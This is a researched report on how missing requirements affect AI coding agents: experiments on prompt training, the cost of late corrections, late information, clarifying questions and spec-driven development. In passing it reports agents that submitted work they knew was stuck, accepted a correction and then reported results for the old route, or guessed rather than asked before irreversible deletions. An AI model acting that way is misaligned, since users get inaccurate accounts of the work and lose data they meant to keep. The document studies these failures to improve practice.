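- Fifteen people had ordinary prompt training. They watched a 20-minute video about clear instructions, personas and output formats, then practised on the same two applications with ChatGPT.

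The score was the average of the share of reference requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the share of desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt. The requirements group improved from 21.9% to 40.9%, a gain of 19.1 points before rounding. The comparison group gained 0.7 points.

Half of that score measures the skill the requirements group had practised. On the stricter measure, GPT-4o's output, the group gained 12.7 points. Its members also spent longer on their final prompts than the comparison group (19 minutes against 14) and wrote more. The test came straight after the training, so it did not measure whether the skill lasts.

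Most of the improvement came from omitting fewer requirements. Omissions fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while incorrect requirements rose slightly from 0.5 to 0.7. Output quality tended to be lower when more requirements were omitted (a correlation of −0.49), but it had almost no relationship with the number of incorrect ones (0.05). There were few incorrect requirements to begin with, so the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that models can correct them.

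Ma and colleagues then tried to close the gap automatically by running the prompts through a popular tool that rewrites and expands them. The comparison group's gain rose to 7.3 points, still well below the requirements group's gain without the tool. The tool often added a message for a tied game, a common feature, but in 51 chances it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning squares.

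The 2025 version of the study also tested the same prompts on OpenAI's o3-mini, a newer model. The gains grew to 23 points for the requirements group and 2 for the comparison group, because o3-mini followed stated requirements more faithfully. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared bare prompts with versions rewritten from a short checklist of role or rules, context, and answer format. Across four tasks and three AI systems, the average score rose from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8. However, the people who ran the systems also graded the answers, and one of the bare prompts was "Generate code for user input", which almost any added detail would improve.

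### What the two experiments support together

Both experiments suggest that general advice about structure does little for a first attempt. The prompt-training video and the light template each produced small gains, while help with specific missing rules produced large ones. The main problem in both seems to have been omission, since the model could usually do the programming and the results improved when people told it more of what the program had to do.

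Training alone may not be enough. The participants in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment had all studied requirements engineering, including invariants and constraints, yet those without a template failed about two thirds of the hidden tests. Apparently they didn't stop to write down any invariants. Including a heading for invariants in the template is an easy way to remind people to write them.

The main results of both experiments come from GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026. Results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3-codex suggest that newer models still miss unstated rules, but those tests used short functions. Neither those tests nor the two experiments with people used a coding agent that could search a project's files for the rules.

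Ma and colleagues' participants could find every requirement by studying the examples, whereas participants given the meeting task had to guess which rules the researchers had chosen. People who delegate real work already know many of the rules, such as when the office closes, but may not think of them while writing. Neither experiment measured how many of these rules a template or a training course would help them remember.

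## Does a misunderstanding cost more the later it is found?

Often nobody notices that a rule was left out until someone tests or uses the program. Software engineers have long believed that correcting a mistake then takes many times the effort of correcting it at the start. This belief, known as the delayed issue effect, is a standard argument for working on requirements before writing code. The largest study of the effect found no steep rise in effort, at least in small projects before delivery. When an AI model does the work, rewriting takes little effort, so the harm from a delay depends mostly on what people do with the result before they notice the mistake.

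### Boehm's curves

In 1976, Barry Boehm of the American defence contractor TRW published figures on how the cost of correcting a mistake rises over the course of a project. He gave a fuller account in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His data came from TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. In the larger projects, the cost of a correction rose about a hundredfold between the requirements stage and delivery. In a shorter version of the figures, a requirements mistake that costs 1 unit to correct straight away costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing.

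Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, says mistakes cost more to fix later because teams have by then built a large stock of designs, code, documents and training material on them, which must be reworked and retested. He adds that most mistakes in large projects are made before coding begins, which is another reason to look for them early. He also cites an IBM study in which inspections of designs and code saved 23% of programmers' time during coding and reduced errors in use by 38%. Those savings are a good reason to do inspections even if the cost of fixing a mistake rises much less than a hundredfold.

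Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that correcting a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, and said they had added "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio nearer 5:1. They also thought that good architecture could reduce the rise in cost for large systems by confining most corrections to small, separate modules.

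Many people who repeated the claim left out these qualifications, and some of their evidence was poor. One popular chart of the hundredfold rise cites a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to a 2021 article in The Register, quoted on Slashdot, that study does not exist, and a textbook that helped spread the figures gives only "course notes" as its source.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) checked nine sources that a NASA paper had cited as studies of the effect. Only one, Boehm's 1981 book, used real data from multiple projects. Four were invented examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and one extrapolated from the number of defects in a single project. The other two gave no traceable data.

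### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Most of the teams were in the United States or Mexico, and they built software such as banking systems, web shops and medical devices. A typical team had six people and finished in about two months. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time in minutes, check their own work against a list of their usual mistakes, and then have colleagues inspect it.

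The logs recorded the stages at which each defect arose and was removed. To estimate the time per defect, the researchers divided the total working time people spent in a review, inspection or test by the number of defects dealt with there. If three people each spent 30 minutes reviewing a design and together dealt with nine defects, the estimate was 10 minutes per defect.

The table covers defects that arose during requirements work. The last column shows the time that the slowest tenth of corrections exceeded.

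| Stage at which the team fixed the defect | Median minutes | Slowest tenth, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements inspection | 12 | 40 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test (one piece of the program) | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test (the pieces together) | 33 | 95 |
| System test (the whole system) | 24 | 126 |

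Under the 1:5:10:50 ratios, a correction that took 13 minutes in requirements review would have taken nearly 11 hours in testing. The actual median times for the three kinds of test were between 10 and 33 minutes, and none of the differences in the table was statistically significant. Correction times for defects that arose in design or coding did not rise steeply either. The only significant increase was for defects that arose in planning, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in requirements review and 24 in unit test.

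Late corrections may well have taken two or three times as long, as the last two rows suggest, even though the study found no significant difference. The researchers counted a difference only if it passed a strict statistical test and was also reasonably large, and the times varied widely within each stage. But the data are strong evidence against a fifty-fold rise in projects of this kind.

Menzies and colleagues found no steep rise even though their way of calculating time per defect tends to exaggerate the time late corrections take, which makes their result more convincing. Jones (2021), in *Software Quality Metrics*, lists cost per defect among the harmful measures of software quality. To see one problem with it, suppose a system test takes ten hours to run however many defects it finds, and each repair takes half an hour. If the test finds 20 defects, the average is one hour per defect.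 If it finds two, the average is five and a half hours, although the repairs were no harder. Menzies and colleagues acknowledged that their method could inflate their figures in this way.

The study has several limits:

- Every project used the same disciplined process, which aims to catch mistakes early. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it.
- Most of the projects were small, and there were too few of any one kind to analyse separately.
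- The data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the classic curves already rise steeply before that point, which is true, but their data cannot show what a mistake costs once customers depend on the software.
- A defect could be as minor as a typing error in a document, and about a quarter of the corrections were simple documentation changes. A misunderstanding about what the customer wanted may be much harder to correct than the median defect.

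### When costs do rise steeply

Some older studies did find steep rises in cost. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), the NASA paper with the nine sources, also makes its own estimates. If a requirements error costs 1 unit to correct immediately, it estimates that correcting it costs 21 to 78 units during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 units once the system is in operation. Menzies and colleagues also mention a 1995 report of an exponential rise at the telecommunications company Nortel, and ratios of 1:137 and 1:117 for large projects, which people from Toshiba and IBM gave at a workshop. Menzies and colleagues could not obtain the raw data behind such figures.

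Other studies found much smaller increases. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. In a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, the cost of changes rose only slowly, which Boehm attributed to the team's early work on the riskiest parts of the architecture.

The type of system probably explains much of this disagreement. Stecklein and colleagues assumed a project like a large spacecraft or a military aircraft, where a late correction can mean rebuilding hardware, and parts in orbit are hard to replace. A two-month web project has little hardware to rebuild. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools and working methods may also have reduced the effect since it was first reported, in the days of punched cards. They present this as a hypothesis, and their data cannot separate the influence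 of modern tools and methods from the effects of project size or the Team Software Process.

### Four costs of finding out late

Boehm's explanation depends on how much work a team has to redo, and AI models have made some of that work very cheap. The cost of a late correction can be split into four parts.

Someone has to notice that the result is wrong and work out why. Faster code generation doesn't make this easier and may make it harder, because a person has more output to check and fewer colleagues have read the request.

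Models save the most effort when work has to be redone. A coding agent might now do in a day much of the speed tuning that took an engineer three months in De Bruijn and Dekkers's cancelled project, but it still couldn't determine what speed the customer would accept.

A model can help repair work built on a misunderstanding if that work consists of code or documents it can open. It cannot easily correct a decision that a manager made from a wrong figure, or retrain staff who have learned the wrong procedure. An agent can also build a great deal on a mistake in one afternoon, so there may be more to repair.

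**Fixing the code cannot undo some kinds of harm.** The mistake may already have led someone to send a confidential email, miss a legal deadline or destroy the only copy of a record.

### The same mistake in two jobs

Suppose a charity's manager asks an agent to find "lapsed members", meaning people who have neither paid nor volunteered for two years. The agent looks only at payments, so it wrongly includes 60 active volunteers. Suppose it makes this mistake in two jobs, one where a throwaway script counts the lapsed members for a presentation and another where a script deletes their records. The charity keeps each nightly backup for 30 days. All the times below are invented.

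| Cost | Count, noticed next day | Count, noticed after three months | Deletion, noticed next day | Deletion, noticed after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 hours to find out why volunteers stopped getting the rota |
| Redoing the script | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Repairing what followed | 5 minutes to change a slide | 1 hour to correct a report that reused the figure | 30 minutes to restore 60 records | 4 days to rebuild records from emails and paper forms |
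| Permanent harm | None | None, unless someone acted on the figure | None | Some training records are gone and some volunteers have left |

Before AI, a programmer might have taken half a day to write either script. The model takes two minutes, no matter when the charity notices the mistake. This saves most of the work of correcting the count, but makes little difference if the charity discovers the deletion after three months.

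The damage from the deletion also rises in jumps. Restoring the records takes about as long on day 20 as on day 2, but on day 31 the last good backup disappears. A team that wants to limit the harm from late discovery should therefore identify the steps that remove a way to recover, and check the result before taking them. It could also keep recovery possible for longer. If the charity kept deleted records for a year, it could still restore them in about half an hour after three months, although some volunteers might have left by then.

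Letting the model guess and then looking at the answer is often sensible for a throwaway count, but it is reckless for a deletion. The agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* made little distinction between these kinds of task.

### Giving an agent the missing information late

Few experiments have varied when an agent receives missing information. Two from 2026 did so directly, but they measured whether the agent finished the task correctly rather than what a correction costs.

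In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 tasks whose instructions were missing the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or background context. They first counted the actions each agent needed with the full instruction. Then they gave it the incomplete instruction and had a simulated user supply the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. The agents could not ask for it. In comparison runs, agents had the full instruction from the start or never received the missing part.

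GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the tool-use tasks. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Task and missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
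| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Code repair, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On the tool-use tasks, it was worth supplying a missing goal almost immediately. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. By the 70% point, the information no longer helped. On code repair, the benefit declined much more slowly, and even information supplied at the 90% point was clearly better than none.

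Gulati and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that receiving information after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never receiving it. The code-repair results contradict this. The clearest support comes from the tool-use tasks, where agents succeeded 25% of the time when information about inputs arrived at the 90% point and 33% of the time when it never arrived. That group had 28 combinations of task and model, so the gap is about two cases. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with full instructions, so timing could make little difference.

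The experiment also measured wasted work by counting the actions that the agent would not have taken with full instructions. On code repair, the average rose from 0.7 at the 10% point to 10.4 at the 90% point. This count overstates the waste, because the agent learned something useful about the project from some of those actions.

Ten wasted actions cost very little, since all 6,348 runs in the study cost about $4,200, or roughly 66 cents each. The late information often failed to help because agents did not redo the work properly. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet file in CSV format, but the agents chose JSON. When the correction came at the 90% point, every model had already finished in the wrong format, although converting the file would have been easy. In another task, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. They rescaled what they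 had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

If an agent has done nothing irreversible, restarting it with the complete instruction may therefore be better than correcting it late in its work. On the tool-use tasks with a missing goal, agents succeeded 80% of the time with full instructions from the start and 39% with a correction at the 90% point. Gulati and colleagues did not test restarts directly, and a restart would not help if the first attempt had already changed something the second one needed.

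*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), an earlier study of chat models, found a similar tendency to stick with early guesses. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the details arrived over several messages than when they came in one complete instruction. The models often made assumptions early, tried to give a final answer too soon, and then relied too heavily on that answer.

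Stronger models may be better at changing course. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave agents 165 tasks on working copies of websites, where each click or entry could change what the agent found later. A simulated user supplied a necessary update at one of four points:

| Model | No update | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
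| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% |

Opus did better when the update came later, perhaps because it could reuse what it had already done on the site. Sonnet's score fell from 47% to 42%, but the difference is only eight tasks and could be due to chance. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models generally suffer from late updates. Their evidence is weak because the published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 at the last three points are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3.1, which suggests a copying error.

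In one of their examples, an agent accepted a correction without carrying it out. It was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user changed the starting point to Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the website's form, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. To succeed, it had to edit the form and calculate both routes again.

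Agents that can ask for missing information tend to ask late. In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, Gulati and colleagues warned agents that critical information might be missing and gave them a way to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal had lost most of its benefit well before these points.

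## Can questions make up for an incomplete instruction?

An agent that asks questions early could avoid many of the problems of a late correction. In one 2026 test, getting answers to its questions raised a model's success at building software from 6% to 49%, compared with 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Much of the remaining gap comes from questions the model never asked, which is also a weakness of interviews between people.

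### The agile case for talking

Agile teams often write a user story as a single sentence on a card and leave out most of the detail on purpose, treating the card as a reminder to discuss it. Ron Jeffries, one of the founders of the agile method Extreme Programming, described this in 2001 as card, conversation and confirmation. The card states the need, the developer and customer talk through the details, and they agree on tests that will show whether the result is right. A gap on the card does little harm as long as the developer can reach the person who wrote it.

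De Bruijn and Dekkers's cancelled project partly supports this view, since workshops with the customer seem to have settled most of what the document left unclear. The conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, which draws its 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, also partly support it. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients revealed only after their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so a developer who stopped there would have missed almost a third.

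### What interviewers miss

Access to the person helps only if the listener notices what to ask. Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues tested this in *Interview Review* (2018) with 42 students at an American and an Australian university. Half played customers and had a week to think of a phone app that someone could build for $30,000. The other half played analysts and interviewed them in 30-minute slots. Each analyst then listened to the recording and noted everything unclear, marking whether they had asked about it during the interview or only now wished they had. A student who had played the customer in a different interview also reviewed the recording.

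The analysts had asked about 32% of all the ambiguities found, and the other 68% were noticed only on review. The two listeners both noticed only 5% of the total, so a third listener would probably have found more. In an earlier trial, also reported in *Interview Review*, Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues (2017) had a researcher and a professional analyst listen to ten student interviews. They found 82 ambiguities, 46% of which the student analysts had missed.

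Practised interviewers might miss less. At the American university, where the course had put more emphasis on ambiguity, students found a much larger share of the ambiguities during the interviews than students at the Australian one did. Some of the 68% may also have been harmless, because the students counted anything that made them want to ask a question, and nobody went back to ask the customers the extra questions. Reviewing took about twice as long as the interview. A chat with an AI model already leaves a transcript, which a second model could review in seconds, but whether it would find the same kinds of gaps is an open question.

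### Agents with part of a bug report

HumanEvalComm (2024) tested whether models asked useful questions about programming problems. An earlier project, ClarifyGPT (2023), generated several programs from one request and asked the user about differences in their behaviour. Like other methods based on disagreement between samples, it misses mistakes that every program shares. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that ClarifyGPT also asks many unnecessary questions, and describes a method that checks whether different answers to a question would lead to programs that behave differently.

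*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in coding agents. It used 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 Python projects. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that kept the technical terms but left out details such as code samples and error messages. Agents then received the full issue, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user whom they had to question. GPT-4o also played the user. It was given the full issue and some of the developers' discussion, and was told which files needed changing. If this information did not answer a question, it replied that it did not know.

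Answers to questions significantly improved the results of all six models, by up to 74% over the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These ratios overstate how much the questions helped, because agents also solved some issues from the summary alone. However, the summaries were vaguer than most incomplete issues that people write, which usually contain some technical detail.

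The agents had to ask questions in that experiment. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full issue or a summary and let it decide whether to ask. Without an instruction to ask, the agents almost never did, even when the summary was plainly inadequate. The researchers also tested a mild instruction to ask if anything was unclear and a strong one stating that success depended on having every detail. The table shows how often each model asked.

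| Model | Mild, summary | Mild, full issue | Strong, summary | Strong, full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 reliably distinguished incomplete issues from complete ones, and only with the strong instruction. Llama asked more questions when told more strongly to ask, but it asked about complete issues just as often as incomplete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, although it programs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

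The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first, then asked an average of four questions about things it could not find there. When the researchers forced Qwen 3 Coder to ask questions, it immediately asked six and got only slightly more information than Claude. Some of its questions were about details it could have found in the code. Llama asked fewer than three questions, and these were often general, such as whether there were any known workarounds.

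### Newer agents ask more

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from 300 programming and database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an unclear term or a contradiction, many of which become visible only once the agent starts working. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Nobody could reasonably guess the answers, and the researchers kept a task only if models almost always failed it without help. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who gives the missing fact if the question targets it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

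To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues combined precision P, the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, with recall R, the share of gaps it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent therefore loses marks for asking about everything as well as for asking too little.

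In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 86% to 17% on the database tasks and from 67% to 1% on the programming tasks.

Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77%, GPT-6 Astra 65%, Claude Opus 4.6 38% and GPT-5.4 10%. The scores appear to be the share of all 300 tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. Since almost no task can be solved by guessing, a score of 77% means that the model usually asked for what it needed. The instructions do encourage asking, because they tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available. Developers may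 also have trained their models for this kind of test. Trinh and colleagues showed that such training works. They rewarded a small model for useful questions, and practice on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

The software around a model can suppress its questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding tools, with their normal settings, on HiL-Bench tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%, although both models score around 40% on the leaderboard. Adding another tool for asking questions and firmer instructions, such as a warning that the agent would fail if it did not ask, raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring the answer from existing code.

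*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes Claude Code's questions as sporadic. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Because people rarely interrupt it, Claude Code could ask more often than they do and still ask only sporadically.

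### Questions before building

*SWE-Clar* is closer to an ordinary commission. An agent reads a client's incomplete request, looks through the supplied files and questions a simulated client, with no set limit. It then builds the software without further help. The researchers also tested two of the nine models on the same tasks without questions and with complete requirements.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
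|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed between half and two thirds of the gap. Some of that gain came from learning technical details that the acceptance tests relied on, such as how to start the program, which the agent often had no other way to find out. The agents also stopped asking too soon. Across all nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the average conversation fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request.

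Letting the agents keep asking questions while they wrote code lowered their success rates, from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The researchers suspect that the agents confused their old assumptions with the new answers, which would fit other agents' trouble with late information.

*SWE-Clar* and HiL-Bench both support inspecting the available files or data first, then asking questions, and only then building, although they seem to conflict because many gaps in HiL-Bench appear only during the work. *SWE-Clar*'s agents could inspect the files before they asked anything. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had the task description and no database access.

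### When the model runs the interview

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could interview a user about requirements before any programming starts. The models worked from 101 requests for websites, each of which left out details of how the site should behave, what it should contain and how it should look. GPT-5.1 played the user and revealed a detail when the interviewer asked about it. The best model drew out only 32% of the missing requirements, and no model found more than a few about visual style. Useful questions often came late in the conversation. Having the models reason step by step made the interviews shorter and more efficient, but did not reliably uncover more requirements.

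Covering the whole subject is harder for models than asking good individual questions. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), GPT-4o's follow-up questions were at least as clear, relevant and informative as those people wrote, and better when the prompt listed common interviewer mistakes. *From Chat to Interview* notes that models chatting freely tend to open with generic questions and often struggle to uncover unstated needs systematically. Its own interviewer therefore draws on structured interview experience when it generates questions.

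It isn't clear that human interviewers would do better on the same websites. Jin and colleagues did not test any, and Breaux and Singhal mention a study in which AI and human interviewers made similar mistakes.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking about everything would waste people's time, so an agent needs some way to choose. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the agent would guess wrong, L is the loss that an answer would avert, and C is the cost of interrupting the person. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the office manager's "used" means opened or changed, and thinks it has a 30% chance of guessing wrong. The manager needs three minutes to read the question, answer it and get back to work. The table applies the rule to two jobs, with invented times.

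| | List the old files | Delete them, with no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong guess (L) | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Expected loss (p × L) | 1.5 minutes | 144 minutes |
| Cost of asking (C) | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Ask? | No | Yes |
| Asking pays if p is above | 60% | 0.6% |

The agent should guess about the list unless its guess is probably wrong, but even a 1% doubt about the deletion justifies a question.

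The rule fails when the agent does not notice that it is guessing. If "changed" is the only meaning it considers, it estimates p as zero, even though the true chance of error may be 30%. The product is then zero however large the loss, so the agent deletes the files without asking. Trinh and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT models they tested in spring 2026, which mostly failed by acting confidently on wrong beliefs and seldom used the option to ask.

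When a mistake would be serious, a team could avoid relying on the agent's own doubt by requiring it to assume at least a 1% chance of error before any step it cannot undo. For the deletion, that gives an expected loss of at least 4.8 minutes, which is more than the time lost by asking. The agent would then have to say which files it was about to delete and why, even if it saw nothing unclear.

Noticing a gap is not always enough either. In 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do what the user wanted, it recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

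### Too many questions and careless answers

The best figures on how many questions people will answer come from online shopping, where the questions are much easier than those about software. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a particular product answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the product's description.

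*Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) found far fewer errors. Its 21 paid participants took a median of five seconds per question and gave wrong answers only 1.5% of the time, so quick answers aren't always careless. But these people only had to describe a known product, whereas someone commissioning software may have to decide immediately about something they have never considered.

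The calculation also has to allow for wrong answers. If e is the chance that the result will still be wrong after the agent has asked, a question is worth asking when (p − e) × L > C. With e at 15%, asking about the deletion still saves 72 minutes on average and takes three. If the agent's own guess had only a 10% chance of being wrong, following the manager's hasty answer would make a wrong result more likely.

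Tests with simulated users probably understate e. In *SWE-Clar*, about 300 of the simulated client's 4,418 replies were wrong in the first draft, and a second model had most of them corrected before the agent saw them. Agents can also misunderstand a correct answer. When the client had fully explained a missing requirement, the nine models still described it incorrectly 3% to 6% of the time.

Questions may also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered an assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check its response, but they did not rate the responses as significantly more useful (5.6 against 5.4 on average). Feeling understood is a poor reason to skip the check, especially if the person answered the questions in a hurry.

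### Stating assumptions instead

An agent can also choose an interpretation, do the work and tell the person what it assumed. For the old files, it might write, "I took 'used' to mean opened. I have moved 212 files to a holding folder and will delete them in 30 days." The work doesn't have to wait for the manager, who can read the message when convenient.

The evidence on this approach is mostly indirect, and some of it is discouraging. An agent can list only the assumptions it knows it made, so the list will omit any guess it did not notice. The reader also has to recognise a wrong assumption, and Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found that programmers in their study often failed to spot faulty rules that a model had written. Participants in *Is That Clear?* rated responses that broke a requirement only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones, which suggests many missed the error or did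 not mind it.

Long lists of decisions would be even harder to check. One task in the Aporia study was to control which users of a website could see which information about each paper. Even that short request leaves open what authors, reviewers and administrators may each see, and if an agent listed every such decision, the user could easily miss the one that mattered.

Stating an assumption works best when a mistake is easy to reverse, as it is while the files are still in the holding folder. Before a permanent deletion, the agent can turn the same statement into a question: "I'll treat files that nobody has opened for a year as unused. Is that right?" In *SWE-Clar*, agents could propose assumptions like this to the client, who confirmed or corrected them, but the scores do not show whether these proposals worked better than open questions.

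## Does writing a detailed specification first pay off with coding agents?

A team can settle the details in writing before an agent starts, rather than waiting for it to ask questions. In spec-driven development, people first prepare a specification, usually with an agent's help, and coding agents then build from it. Experiments so far suggest that this helps most when the work is complicated and when the specification contains facts the agent couldn't find out for itself. On small jobs, it mostly gives people more to read.

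### Two older objections

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against instructing computers in ordinary language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). A formal text, such as an equation or a program, must obey a few simple rules that exclude many kinds of nonsense people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. He wrote that the naturalness of ordinary language comes down to the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also doubted that giving the machine more of the work would make life easier for people, because a new way of communicating can create extra work on both sides.

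Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to build as to use. He was too pessimistic, since people with no training in formal notation now get working programs from coding agents. His argument that formal notation rules out nonsense that natural language allows holds up better. An agent translates the request into a programming language, whose rules catch some mistakes, but those rules apply only to the code. They would catch a misspelt command but allow a script that deletes the price list. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* that a compiler may reject faulty input and a colleague may ask about it, whereas an agent may decide how to resolve it without telling the user.

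Formal notation wouldn't have fully protected the office manager, though, because a formal rule can be clear and still use the wrong date.

William Swartout and Robert Balzer made a different objection in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982). Some of their colleagues wanted developers to complete the specification before starting to build, but Swartout and Balzer gave two reasons why this doesn't work. First, the available technology may force developers to change the specification. If they store a list in a fixed amount of memory, for example, the program gains a size limit that wasn't in the specification. Second, building can suggest improvements. Developers who reuse an existing search routine in a text editor may find that it accepts wildcards and decide to offer them to users.

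Agents haven't removed either reason. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 people who make or use tools for spec-driven development, Reddit discussions, and 266 active public projects. Interviewees' ideas of what they wanted kept developing as they built, and some who began with only a vague idea made a prototype first. From a sample of 1,000 documents classified by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers estimate that 77.6% of the specification files also describe how to build the software, which the two most common tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, tell users to leave out. Swartout and Balzer would have expected this mixture, although part of it arises simply because people add details they think the agent lacks, such as how an internal system responds to errors.

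### How it works in Spec Kit and Kiro

Spec-driven development barely existed before 2025. By July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues had found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects.

GitHub's own Spec Kit adds a series of commands to an existing coding agent:

1. **Constitution.** The team records rules for the whole project, such as which tests every change needs.
2. **Specify.** Someone describes what they want, and the agent drafts a specification of what the software should do.
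3. **Plan.** The agent looks through the existing code and drafts a technical plan.
4. **Tasks.** The agent splits the plan into small jobs.
5. **Implement.** The agent works through the jobs and writes the code.

GitHub expects people to check and correct the documents at each stage.

Amazon's Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses three documents. For the office clean-up, the requirements file would hold user stories with acceptance criteria, the design file would explain how the program reads the dates, and the tasks file would list the agent's coding steps.

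In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks distinguishes three approaches by what happens to the specification once the code exists.

| Approach | After the first version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | The team works from the code and lets the specification lapse | Nobody can rely on the old document |
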